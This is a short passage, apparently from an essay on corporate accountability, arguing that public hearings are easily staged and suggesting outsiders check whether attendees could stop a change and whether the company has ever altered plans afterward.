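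A hearing is the easiest of the four to stage, because the company can invite its critics and then do what it had already planned. Outsiders should check whether anyone at the hearing had the power to stop the change, and whether the company has ever altered a plan after a hearing.
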